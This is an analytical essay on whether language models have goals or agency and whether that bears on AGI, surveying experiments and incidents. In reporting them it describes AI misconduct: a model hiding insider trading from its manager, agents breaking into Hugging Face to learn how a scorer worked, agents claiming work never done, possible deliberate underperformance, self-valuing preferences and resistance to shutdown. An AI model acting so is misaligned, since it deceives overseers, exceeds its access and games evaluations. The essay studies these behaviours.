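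Models have not always been good at this. In *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023), Alisa Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4 to spell out the possible meanings of ambiguous sentences. Human judges accepted 32 per cent of its interpretations, compared with 90 per cent of those in the researchers' own collection. GPT-4 is far behind current models, but even its score suggests it had some of this ability, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that algorithms never encounter the problem.

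Also in 2023, Mika Koivisto and Simone Grassini asked three chatbots and 256 people for creative uses of a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The chatbots' ideas scored higher on average, although the best human ideas matched or beat them. Some of these uses may have been in the chatbots' training data. Listing uses on request is also easier than noticing, halfway through another task, that the engine block on the desk would open the coconut. Newer models still miss what an experienced person would notice. In Epoch AI's test, for example, GPT-6 Astra mistook the effects of its own settings for a finding.

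The evidence therefore suggests that machines are worse than people at judging relevance in some situations, but it doesn't show that they always will be. Jaeger can still say that nothing is relevant *to* the model, which only works out what is relevant to its users. That may be true, but it follows from his claim that the model has no goals of its own, so it isn't a separate reason to think there are things machines will be unable to do.

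### Agents that had to pay their way

In *Transforming Agency* (2025), Barandiaran and Lola Almendros argue that language models fall short of the 2009 conditions for agency, and they describe ChatGPT as a library that talks. In their view, a language model isn't an individual in the required sense, because its own activity doesn't produce it or even directly affect it. They also argue that it has no norms of its own, and that it is only partly the source of its interactions, since it doesn't start and sustain them itself. Engineers can partly fix this last fault by running an AI agent on a timer, but giving it something of its own to gain or lose is much harder.

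In *OpenLife*, Masumori, Doi and colleagues (2026) tried to make AI agents' survival depend on money. They ran six agents on the open internet for about twelve weeks, using language models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The agents had long-term memories and no assigned tasks, and they could rewrite the files that described who they were and how they should act. Every call to the language model cost money, and an agent that ran out counted as dead.

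One of the agents composed more than a thousand pieces of music. The agents also warned one another about a fraudulent job site and designed a system to confirm that another agent was genuine. An agent that later called itself sami at first spent most of its daily budget waking every five minutes during the night and going back to sleep. After the researchers lengthened the interval, it rewrote its description of itself to include a greeting to "the next self who wakes up".

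None of the agents earned enough to survive. They started with $600, and from 9 May the researchers gave them $15 a day. Sami turned its essays into a book and sold one copy for $5.

It is also unclear how much the agents cared about surviving. The researchers built them on software that included an instruction not to pursue goals such as self-preservation. In late April, the researchers replaced that instruction with a description of the agents as artificial life. Activity that the agents started themselves then rose steeply, and Masumori and colleagues say they can't cleanly separate the effect of the new wording from behaviour that emerged on its own. Running the same agents on the same budget, but describing them as bookkeepers, would help show whether the budget or the wording made the difference.

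A budget is also a poor substitute for metabolism. A starving cell decays, but when an agent runs out of money, its files remain intact and anyone can restart it by adding funds. The agents came closest to making themselves when they rewrote the text that shaped their next session. Masumori and colleagues do not claim that the agents achieve closure or autopoiesis.

They noticed that a language model good at solving problems others gave it was "markedly weaker" at finding and solving the problems that would keep it running. Jaeger would expect this of a system that doesn't need anything. But developers mostly train models on assigned tasks, and many websites require a phone number or proof that the user is human. A person with no phone number, bank account or legal identity would also struggle to earn $15 a day online.

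## Do language models have goals of their own?

The OpenLife agents may have wanted to survive, or they may only have been acting out the researchers' description of them as artificial life. The same doubt applies whenever a language model seems to want something. A goal is intrinsic if it comes from the system itself, and derived if designers or users supplied it. Some sceptics accept that models have derived goals, as a chess program has the goal of winning. Others think models have no goals, because nothing inside a model means anything to it.

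### Symbols without meaning

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book. People outside push questions in Chinese under the door. He looks up the shapes in the book and sends back the shapes it prescribes. If the book is good enough, the people outside will think they are writing to a Chinese speaker, yet he doesn't understand a word. Searle held that a computer is in the same position, because it also handles symbols only by their form, and the symbols have meaning only for its users. If he is right, a chatbot that writes "I want to help" doesn't want anything.

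*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (Keshet, 2026) makes the same distinction with a thermometer that reads 22°C. If the reading is wrong, the thermometer is malfunctioning, but it isn't mistaken in the way a person is who thinks there is a dog in the yard when there isn't. This is because the reading is about the temperature only for the people who look at it.

The best-known answer to Searle is the systems reply. The man doesn't understand Chinese, but perhaps the whole system of man, book and notes does. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system and still wouldn't understand Chinese. Defenders of the reply say that his head would then contain two sets of beliefs. If someone asked him in English and then in Chinese whether he liked tea, he might give different answers. His inability to find the second set by looking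 inward doesn't show that it isn't there.

Keshet adds that a model trained only on text knows words only through other words. He thinks images help little, because models that also process images still rely mostly on text and sometimes describe things that aren't in the picture. Better training might fix that fault in current models, but Searle's argument would apply to any program, even one that answered perfectly.

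In *Against Coercion*, Sekatskaya (2026) defends functionalism, the view that a mental state counts as a belief or a desire because of what it does. She argues that sceptics confuse the task a model is trained on with the mechanism it develops to do it. Predicting text well may require representing the world internally, as the Othello network came to represent the board. She cites research by Gurnee and colleagues on a shared workspace inside Claude models. The contents of this workspace affect the models' planning before they write anything. She calls current reasoning models "emergent agents" and expects full agency only from systems with more continuity over time and a stable personality.

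The research she cites is good evidence that models represent things, but a model can represent a goal without having it, just as a novelist can work out what a murderer would do next without wanting anyone dead.

### Playing a part

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds argued in 2023 that a chatbot is always playing a character. Its network has learned from the writing of millions of people and can continue a text in many of their voices. Developers train it to play a helpful assistant, but a clever user can often get it to play somebody else. On this view, the characters have goals the way Hamlet does, and there is no single agent behind them.

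Their best example is the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and then answers questions about it. A chatbot also claims to have thought of an object, and at the end it might say it was a mouse. But the chatbot never settled on an object, so if the user has it generate the last answer again, it may say hamster instead, which fits the earlier answers just as well.

Shkolnikov (2026) gives a stricter version in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*. A user asks a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 in secret and reply only "DONE". The software always takes the most probable token until the user asks for the number, then selects tokens at random. One run may produce 7 and another 3. Since all the runs were in the same state before the question, the model can't have chosen different numbers earlier. When a model reports what it had in mind, it may therefore be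 making up the answer on the spot.

This is a real difference from people, but it matters less for systems that keep notes. If an AI agent writes down a plan on Monday and follows it on Wednesday, it had a settled plan on Tuesday too, and anyone can read it.

Shkolnikov also warns against treating a character's objective as the model's own. He discusses an experiment in which GPT-4, playing a stock trader, used an inside tip and then hid this from its manager. The researchers hadn't told it to lie, but they had supplied the role and the pressure to make money. He compares such a model to a person reading out somebody else's misleading script.

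The comparison with acting has a weakness, however. An actor who plays Hamlet has a life outside the play, so we know what it means to say that he doesn't share Hamlet's goals. A model has no such life outside its roles. If it plays the same assistant in almost every conversation, and that character's aims guide what it does, it isn't clear what further goals it would need for those aims to count as real. Shanahan's view is a serious objection to the claim that models have the reflective agency Frankfurt and Bratman describe, which requires a lasting standpoint. It is a weaker objection to attributing goals to models on Dennett's account, because we can also predict what a character will do from its desires.

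### Is sampling a kind of choice?

Keshet's main argument is about moral responsibility. In outline, it goes:

1. Only an agent that can commit itself to something can be morally responsible.
2. To commit itself, an agent needs thoughts that mean something to it, and it must be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. Free will, in the sense that matters for responsibility, consists of these abilities.
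4. Language models have neither.
5. So language models are not morally responsible for anything.

The title refers to how a model produces its answers. Suppose the network gives "yes" a 70 per cent probability and "no" 30 per cent. The software then draws one at random, and a second run may give the opposite answer. Keshet argues that this randomness makes the output unpredictable but doesn't make anyone its author, even though the draw could look like a choice.

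He is right about that, but sampling matters little to his conclusion. Developers can switch the randomness off, and he would still say that the model hadn't chosen. When the network gives "no" a probability of 99.9 per cent, the draw hardly affects the answer, so explaining the answer means explaining why the network favoured "no" so strongly. For the same reason, Shkolnikov looks for a model's preferences in these probabilities rather than in the token the software drew.

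The argument therefore depends on Keshet's claim that models don't weigh reasons. He notes that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and in another justify breaking them, without being able to reconcile the two. People are also inconsistent, but they can usually see the conflict when someone points it out. Current models can often do this too when given both statements.

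Keshet also writes that sampling plays no part in training. This is true of learning to predict text, but not of reinforcement learning, which requires the model to sample its own attempts. He says that even a reasoning model only selects among outputs statistically, but someone could equally say that a brain only passes signals between cells. List's point about levels of description applies here, since an accurate account of the parts doesn't show that the whole has no reasons.

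Even if the whole argument succeeded, it would leave open whether models have goals. A dog wants its dinner and a toddler wants a toy, though neither can make a promise or deserve moral blame.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, gives a different reason why models can't make commitments. In his view, being committed means holding a position in a human practice, where others can challenge you and you bear the consequences. No behaviour could prove that a model holds such a position, but he leaves open whether future institutions could give it one. If they could, new laws might enable a model to make commitments without any change to its weights. Fenoglio's account is useful for deciding who should answer for a chatbot's mistakes, but not for deciding whether the chatbot is trying to do anything. A person can have goals without being answerable to anyone, as a castaway searching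 for water does.

### Can a trained goal be one's own?

Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman use interpretationism, a family of theories, including Dennett's, according to which a system has whatever beliefs and desires best explain its behaviour. They take seriously the idea that ChatGPT wants to be helpful, honest and harmless. A common alternative, that it wants only to predict the next word, explains its behaviour badly. Given an exam question, ChatGPT answers it, whereas a network that merely continued web pages might follow it with another question.

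People make such interpretations easily, which is a reason for caution. In the 1960s users confided in ELIZA, a program that mostly turned their own statements into questions. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, discuss a possible evolutionary explanation, which is that people readily see agents where there are none because overlooking a predator was far more dangerous for our ancestors than mistaking a bush for one. They add that more fluent models may simply strengthen the illusion. An interpretationist can reply that a good interpretation must also predict what a model will do in new situations, which researchers can test.

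Patrick Butlin bases his argument on reinforcement learning instead of interpretation. A system that learns this way acts as it does because of the results of its earlier actions. Butlin argues that this is enough for a minimal kind of agency, and that systems which also use a model of their environment to look ahead can act for reasons. His argument partly answers Sutton's complaint that imitation gives a system no goal. A programming model may run the tests after changing a file because attempts that did so earned more reward. But a habit can form in the same way. Kenton and colleagues' test helps distinguish habits from goal-directed behavior, since a system that acts for the sake of an outcome should change its methods when they stop producing it.

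A critic can still object that any goal a model acquires in training belongs to its developers, because they chose the rewards. But the same reasoning would apply to people, who don't choose their upbringing. A woman whose parents made her practise the violin every day may now love it, and it would be odd to say that the love is really her parents'.

Some outside influences do seem to matter. Alfred Mele imagined two philosophers, Ann and Beth. Ann works hard because she has come to care about philosophy over many years. Beth is more relaxed until her dean secretly has her brainwashed into caring exactly as Ann does. Many people feel Beth's new devotion isn't her own. Frankfurt thought it made no difference how a person came to have her motives, as long as she now identifies with them.

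Even if Mele is right, the brainwashing seems wrong largely because it overrode what Beth already valued. A model's first training has no earlier values to override, so it is more like a childhood. Retraining a finished model to want something else would be more like what happened to Beth. So even if people gave a model its goals, that doesn't prove the goals can't be its own. The model must still have something that works as a goal, and there is now a good deal of experimental evidence on whether models do.

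### How hard do models try?

A system with a goal should use its abilities to reach it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tested how fully eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic did this. They defined

Goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result its abilities allow − random result)

A score of 0 means that a model did no better than chance, and 1 means that it did as well as its abilities allowed, so even a model with little skill can score 1.

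In one task, a model had to build the tallest tower it could using two of up to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10 per cent. Averaging four readings halves the error. The researchers also separately asked each model to estimate the height of one block, and used the results to calculate how tall its towers would be if it always measured that carefully. Suppose that random towers average 15 cm, careful measurement would give 17 cm, and the model's towers average 16.5 cm. The model has then gained 1.5 cm over random towers out of a possible 2 cm, so its score is 0.75.

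Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was only one step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they still fell short of what it could have built. The models ranked in roughly the same order on every task, so the score seems to reflect a fairly stable trait. However, all eight models are now old, and the researchers left out reasoning models because these often made up the environment's replies.

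The results fit accounts on which agency comes in degrees, such as Chai and Railton's. They don't show whether the models meet Barandiaran and colleagues' requirement that an agent have norms of its own, because the researchers supplied every goal. A model that scores low because it skimps on measuring may lack drive, or it may be pursuing another goal, since developers may have trained it to be brief and to finish quickly.

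### Do they stick to a goal?

An agent that works for days also has to keep pursuing the same goal. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike et al., 2025) found that all the agents tested tended to drift from their instructions during long tasks, especially under pressure. They drifted partly because they increasingly continued patterns from earlier in the task.

In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. Each model ran a simulated investment fund and had instructions to maximise profit, while news and messages pressed it to favour companies with low emissions. The researchers measured drift, in effect, as the share of the fund's money in the wrong stocks. Over 30 rounds the older GPT-4o-mini drifted, but the newer models hardly did.

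The researchers then had the newer models take over a fund from GPT-4o-mini, which had drifted from its goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift, even though their input still included the instruction to maximise profit. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually recognised the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini reliably returned to maximising profit.

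In another test, the researchers changed the instruction from maximising profit to minimising emissions after 15 rounds. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept pursuing profit. Qwen had also continued a pattern that a different model began, so it was probably carrying on with whatever its record contained rather than holding on to the old goal. We would expect this on Shanahan's view, since the model would be continuing the character it found in the record. People do something similar when they take over a job and keep their predecessor's arrangements.

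GPT-5.1 is harder to explain in this way, because it followed its instructions whatever the record contained. It therefore has some of the steadiness that Bratman expects of a planner. But it switched to minimising emissions as soon as the instructions changed. That suggests it was committed to following instructions, and the experiment gives no sign that it cared about profit.

### Preferences that nobody assigned

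Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for preferences that researchers hadn't supplied. They gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property, and asked which they preferred. They presented the options in both orders. Then they gave each outcome x an average value μ(x) and a spread σ(x), chosen to fit the model's answers as closely as possible:

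P(x preferred to y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ(x)² + σ(y)²)]

The function Φ converts the result in the brackets into a probability. A result of 0 gives 50 per cent and 1 gives 84 per cent. If a model had no consistent preferences, the formula would fit its answers badly.

The formula fitted larger models better. In less than 1 per cent of sets of three outcomes, the largest models contradicted themselves by preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, compared with a quarter for random answers. No developer would want some of the preferences, such as valuing an AI's own existence above human well-being.

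In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) doubt that answers of this kind reveal stable values. They put 180 survey questions to five models and changed only the format, for example by reversing the order of the answers. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between countries. Khan and colleagues also report that the main findings of Mazeika and colleagues don't hold up when a model is free to say that it is indifferent. A person who hardly cares whether she drinks tea or coffee will still seem to have a preference if she has to choose a hundred times.

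*Framing Matters* (2026) cites further studies in which models gave different answers to questions that differed in wording but not in meaning. People's answers also depend on wording, so a model could have preferences even if its answers are somewhat unstable. But a preference that disappears when the model is allowed to answer "neither" is unlikely to be a desire.

Choosing an outcome in a questionnaire also has no consequences for the model. In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) therefore had 20 models, including GPT 5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, start work on whatever they chose. A model might have to choose between converting 20 or 40 temperatures to Celsius, or between writing 20 or 40 crossword clues. Models generally chose the shorter version more often when the work was tedious, and this difference was larger in more capable models. Models also avoided questions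 whose honest answer would be unwelcome, and preferred technical work to real estate work.

When free to write anything, the models mostly wrote contemplative essays, with memory as the most common theme. Nearly all of them liked best the questions that led to the kind of writing they chose on their own. Their interests differed more when they had access to the web and other tools. GPT 5.4 read astronomy news, and Claude Opus 4.6 drew mathematical patterns.

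More capable models again had more consistent preferences, but some of the weaker ones tended to pick an option because of where it appeared. When Wang and colleagues left out the models with the strongest position bias, the trend weakened for questions and was no longer statistically significant for professional tasks.

Wang and colleagues call many of these preferences emergent, because developers have no obvious reason to train a model to avoid tedious work. If the preferences are emergent, they would be the best candidates so far for goals that nobody supplied. But the researchers had no access to versions of the models from before fine-tuning, so they couldn't check whether the preferences came from the original training text. People often complain about dull work, and a model could easily pick up the attitude from them. On Dennett's account, the origin of the preference wouldn't matter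 as long as attributing a dislike of tedium predicts what a model will choose. Frankfurt would also want to know whether the model endorses its dislike or would rather be free of it, which the experiment didn't test.

### Will a model work for what it prefers?

People usually try harder for something they want. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether language models do too. They first worked out the preferences of seven newer models using Mazeika and colleagues' method. The resulting rankings correctly predicted 94.4 per cent of choices that had not been used to build them, so the earlier finding of coherent choices also holds for these models.

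They then asked the models to write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. One version offered an outcome that the model ranked highly, and the other offered one that it ranked low. A panel of AI judges compared the two pieces of work without knowing which version of the prompt had produced each.

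The work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models could have done better, because their work won 76.8 per cent of the time when the researchers urged them to make an effort, and 61.2 per cent when the researchers called them "world-class" instead of "skilled".

This is a problem for anyone who takes the rankings to be desires in Davidson's sense, since a desire should help to cause action. The rankings also seem to lack what List calls causal control, at least over the quality of a model's work. But many of the less preferred outcomes were still good, such as saving lives in a country the model ranked low, and a decent person would try hard for those too. The models did respond to a stronger contrast. When winning would fund something harmful, their work won only 40.5 per cent of the time against work done with no outcome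 at stake. They may have been holding back on purpose, or the harmful text may have disrupted their writing.

A model's statements about its preferences may also be poor evidence of its goals. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) inferred preferences from models' choices between actions with uncertain results. The inferred preferences described the models' later behaviour much better than the models' own statements did. This supports Dennett and List, who identify desires by what best explains behaviour. It counts against relying on Anscombe's idea that agents know their own reasons, though people also misreport what they want.

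### What were the Hugging Face agents after?

An incident outside these experiments also provides evidence about models' aims. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents had taken part. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to get the answers, as might have been expected.

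This aim probably grew out of one that people had given them. Training rewards high scores, and knowing how scores are calculated helps a system that has learned to pursue them. A goal that serves another goal can be new and dangerous without being intrinsic. Dennett and List would still have good reason to call the agents' behaviour goal-directed, because it is hard to explain why so many of them worked on the same thing without mentioning what they were trying to find out. The incident isn't evidence that the agents meet Barandiaran and colleagues' conditions, since an agent that scored zero would have been as intact as one with full marks.

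METR's conclusion is also less certain than a finding about what the agents did. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, so some may have picked up the aim from others, much as Qwen3-235B picked up its drift from GPT-4o-mini. The agents' explanations may also not have described why they acted as they did, for the reason Shkolnikov gives. A better test would be to rerun the same agents in a simulated environment after telling half of them exactly how the scorer works. If METR is right, those agents should be much less likely to try to break in.

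## If machines lack agency, does it follow that AGI is distant?

Jaeger thinks that a machine without agency can never be generally intelligent. He takes his idea of general intelligence from Herbert Roitblat's book *Algorithms Are Not Enough* (2020), which lists seven features:

- reasoning
- solving problems
- learning
- using common sense
- setting and adjusting one's own goals
- dealing with ambiguous and ill-defined situations
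- finding new ways to represent what one knows

According to Jaeger, AI research deals only with the first three, because the other four resist any formal description. In outline, his argument is:

1. General intelligence includes setting one's own goals and dealing with ill-defined situations.
2. Only agents can do these things.
3. Algorithms are not agents.
4. So algorithms will not have general intelligence.

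The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject one of them. The first premise is true by definition on Jaeger's account, but false if AGI is defined by performance. Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, for example, doesn't test whether a system has goals of its own. Definitions based on paid work hardly require such goals either, because in most jobs people work towards goals that somebody else chose. An accountant isn't worse at accounting because her employer decides which accounts she checks.

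The second premise is ambiguous. "Setting one's own goals" can mean wanting something for its own sake or working out what to do when nobody has said exactly what is needed. A scientist whose manager tells her to find something worth studying has to work out what to do, and so would an AI that replaced her. Jaeger's bacterium has its own goals but can't choose a research topic, so agency isn't enough for that ability. His argument matters for performance-based definitions of AGI only if agency is necessary for that ability.

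### What should machines without agency be bad at?

If agency is necessary for general intelligence, AI that lacks it should have trouble with at least three things, however good it becomes at well-defined tasks: choosing research problems worth working on, reframing a badly posed problem, and working for days without anyone telling it what to do next. A system that wants nothing would have no reason to prefer one problem to another or to be dissatisfied with a poor result. Scientific research, which AI companies are eager to automate, requires all three abilities.

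OpenAI says that people still set its research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. *rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) cites a METR assessment of four leading AI companies, which found no evidence that any of them relied on AI agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. These statements fit Jaeger's view but are weak evidence for it, because a company that wants to stay in control might leave such decisions to its staff even if its models could make them well.

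### Good engineers, poor researchers

Experiments provide better evidence. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave an AI agent the main research questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables receives data unlike its training data. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.8, worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 to spend on model calls and rented chips for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the results on a scale from 1 to 6.

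The agents did all the engineering except for one software bug that people had to fix. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the eleven collaborators who answered a survey beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't resolve. But the agents' two papers scored 2 and 1, both clear rejections.

The agents started well, with hypotheses that resembled the human authors' early ideas, but they tested these on small or artificial datasets and gave up on them too quickly. The agent working on the detector rejected six approaches within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left, but instead of starting again, it wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the human authors, called this "a huge leap". The agent had reframed the problem, but only by replacing a hard question with an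 easier one.

Both agents had their drafts reviewed by other AI systems, including a reviewer of their own that never recommended acceptance. They responded by adding caveats. One declared itself finished seven hours before the deadline, shortly after another rejection, and both left more than half of their $3,000 unspent.

Jaeger would expect this of a system to which nothing matters. But when Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detector experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol, it made the opposite mistake and spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days. A lack of drive can't easily explain that. Kirgis and colleagues suspect agents misjudge how much they can do in an hour because they learned from the writing of people, who work at a very different speed.

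Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew they were grading AI-written work. They may also have preferred their own approach. The team, which includes Narayanan and Kapoor, acknowledges that some of its members are known for doubting that runaway AI self-improvement is imminent. The agents had no option to report that they had nothing worth publishing.

### Choosing what to study

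Kirgis's team supplied the research questions, but later experiments have let AI agents choose them. In October 2026, Kanke gave six newer models seven recent papers on language technology. For each paper, the models had to propose five small experiments and rank them by how worthwhile they were. Other AI systems carried out the experiments and judged the results.

The judges considered 194 of the 415 proposals sound, valuable and new, which is more than one would expect if the systems couldn't tell what matters. But 44 per cent of the proposals also appeared on lists of obvious next steps, and only 5 per cent opened a new direction. The models weren't very good at ranking their own ideas. Their first choice was the judges' favourite more often than a random choice, but Kanke couldn't show that it was any better than the idea they had written down first. The study compared models only with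 one another, so it isn't clear that people would do better.

Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, gave AI agents more freedom. In the first trial, which specified no subject, the agent thought of two ideas, chose a calculation in a classic probability problem and finished in about 12 minutes of the three hours it had. In a later trial on computer science, nearly half of the agent's ideas were about topics such as compression and storage, apparently because its instructions limited its storage. When Fujimura replaced the subject with a hint about helping society, 14 of 15 ideas concerned social problems.

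After 13 trials, Fujimura's system produced five complete papers in a row with no human research advice during the runs. AI reviewers rated them at or near the standard of a conference workshop, where researchers often present early work. By then, however, the agent had 2,400 words of instructions on how to find a good question, so some of the judgement was Fujimura's. Human scientists also respond to hints about what to study, such as a new source of funding, but few would choose a topic based on the size of their hard disk, as the agent did.

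The largest trial took place on the website alphaXiv from August to November 2026, when nearly a thousand agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies. People set the general directions. Two AI judges compared 202 of the studies with recent human papers, according to the Russian news report *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026):

| Average score out of 10 | AI agents | People |
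|---|---|---|
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Claims match the evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The lower scores for novelty and significance fit the organisers' observation that the agents often chose familiar topics and small variations on existing tests. But the judges' scores may not be reliable. They averaged 9 out of 10 for rigour, yet Kiến Thức's *Gần 1.000 AI cùng nghiên cứu khoa học, kết quả bất ngờ* reports that when reviewers reran the code to follow up serious criticisms, they overturned the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases.

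### Is missing agency to blame?

The experiments support Jaeger's prediction that AI is worse at judging what matters than at carrying out a well-defined task, but they don't show that a lack of agency is the reason. If it were, AI agents should do much better once a person has chosen the goal and defined success.

In *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026), scientists who work or used to work at American national laboratories suggested 15 research directions and listed the conditions that a good paper would have to meet. Nine AI agents each wrote a paper on every direction. None of the 135 papers met every condition, and 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work that the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted its own records. The agents still had to decide which experiments to run, so some of their failures may have come from poor judgement.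 But an agent doesn't need goals of its own to avoid reporting an experiment that never took place.

Jaeger's explanation also doesn't account for the large differences between models, since none of them is alive. In Kanke's experiment, the four larger models averaged about three sound, valuable and new proposals out of five, and the two smaller ones about one. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol produced two thirds of the ideas that went beyond the original paper in a way few researchers would have thought of. Something other than agency in Jaeger's sense makes some models better at this, and developers may be able to improve it further.

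Kirgis and colleagues suggest one way to do so. If AI reviewers can tell good research from bad, developers could use their verdicts as rewards in reinforcement learning. Nobody knows yet whether AI reviewers can tell the difference, because those in the study saw only bad papers and might have rejected good ones too.

Jaeger could still say that a model which chose excellent problems would only be imitating judgement. But an employer, or anyone who defines AGI by performance, would have little reason to care. If AGI is defined by performance, its distance depends on how quickly such abilities improve. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents completed 35 per cent of four-to-eight-hour research tasks without help in October 2026, up from 13 per cent in March. It adds that they still struggled with research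 judgement and planning experiments.

### Can something be dangerous without being an agent?

Jaeger considers it extremely unlikely that an AI will escape human control and pursue its own aims, so he thinks governments should concentrate on the dangers of existing tools. He wants urgent regulation, particularly of deceptive uses, and thinks people should always be able to tell a program from a person.

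Those aims are reasonable and don't depend on his view of agency, but they don't justify neglecting the dangers of machines that pursue goals without supervision. Jaeger accepts that algorithms can have purposes, select tasks without direct human intervention, and beat people at complicated planning. Those abilities could be enough to do a great deal of damage. A virus isn't an agent by Jaeger's standard either, because it has no metabolism and can't make its own parts outside a host cell, yet it can cause a pandemic. Hugging Face also had to deal with the break-in by OpenAI's agents, whether or not the agents' goals were really their own.

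If Jaeger is right, today's machines have no built-in drive to stay alive, but a machine could resist being switched off without one. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot whose job is to fetch coffee. It can't do that if it is switched off, so if it plans well enough, it might try to stop people from switching it off.

A better argument for Jaeger's policy is that AI performs badly in ill-defined situations. If that continues, an AI's harmful plans would often fail when something unexpected happened. This offers some reassurance about such plans, but much less about accidents, which become more likely when a system misunderstands its situation.

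### Who is responsible?

In *Agents without Agency*, a paper for the 2025 AAAI/ACM conference on AI, Ethics and Society, Timaite and Castelle argue that companies benefit from convincing the public that their models are agents, because people may then blame the model for any harm instead of the company. They draw on sociology and anthropology to argue that agency is a status people attribute to one another, rather than a property that an individual has more or less of, and that it can vary with the observer and the legal context. In one study they cite, some people regarded a chatbot as an agent and others did not.

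They disagree with Jaeger, who thinks agency is a real property of living things. In their view, he and the companies both mistakenly look for agency inside the individual.

Air Canada once argued in effect that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The chatbot had wrongly told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after he had flown, and he took the airline to a Canadian tribunal. In 2024 the tribunal rejected this argument without needing a theory of agency, and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

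If machines aren't agents, they can't be to blame, but we still have to determine who is. Jaeger says responsibility lies "with us human agents", which leaves many candidates. Suppose a hospital's AI agent deletes patients' records. The developer may have trained it badly, the hospital may have given it too much access, or an employee may have written careless instructions. Calling the system a tool could help the developer avoid blame, because people don't usually blame a hammer's maker for what a carpenter does with it.

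Accepting that machines are agents wouldn't excuse their makers either. Employers are often liable for what their staff do at work, and owners for what their dogs do, even though staff and dogs can act. To decide who should pay for the lost records, a court would ask who controlled the system, who could have foreseen the damage and who could have prevented it. It could answer these questions without deciding whether the system was an agent.
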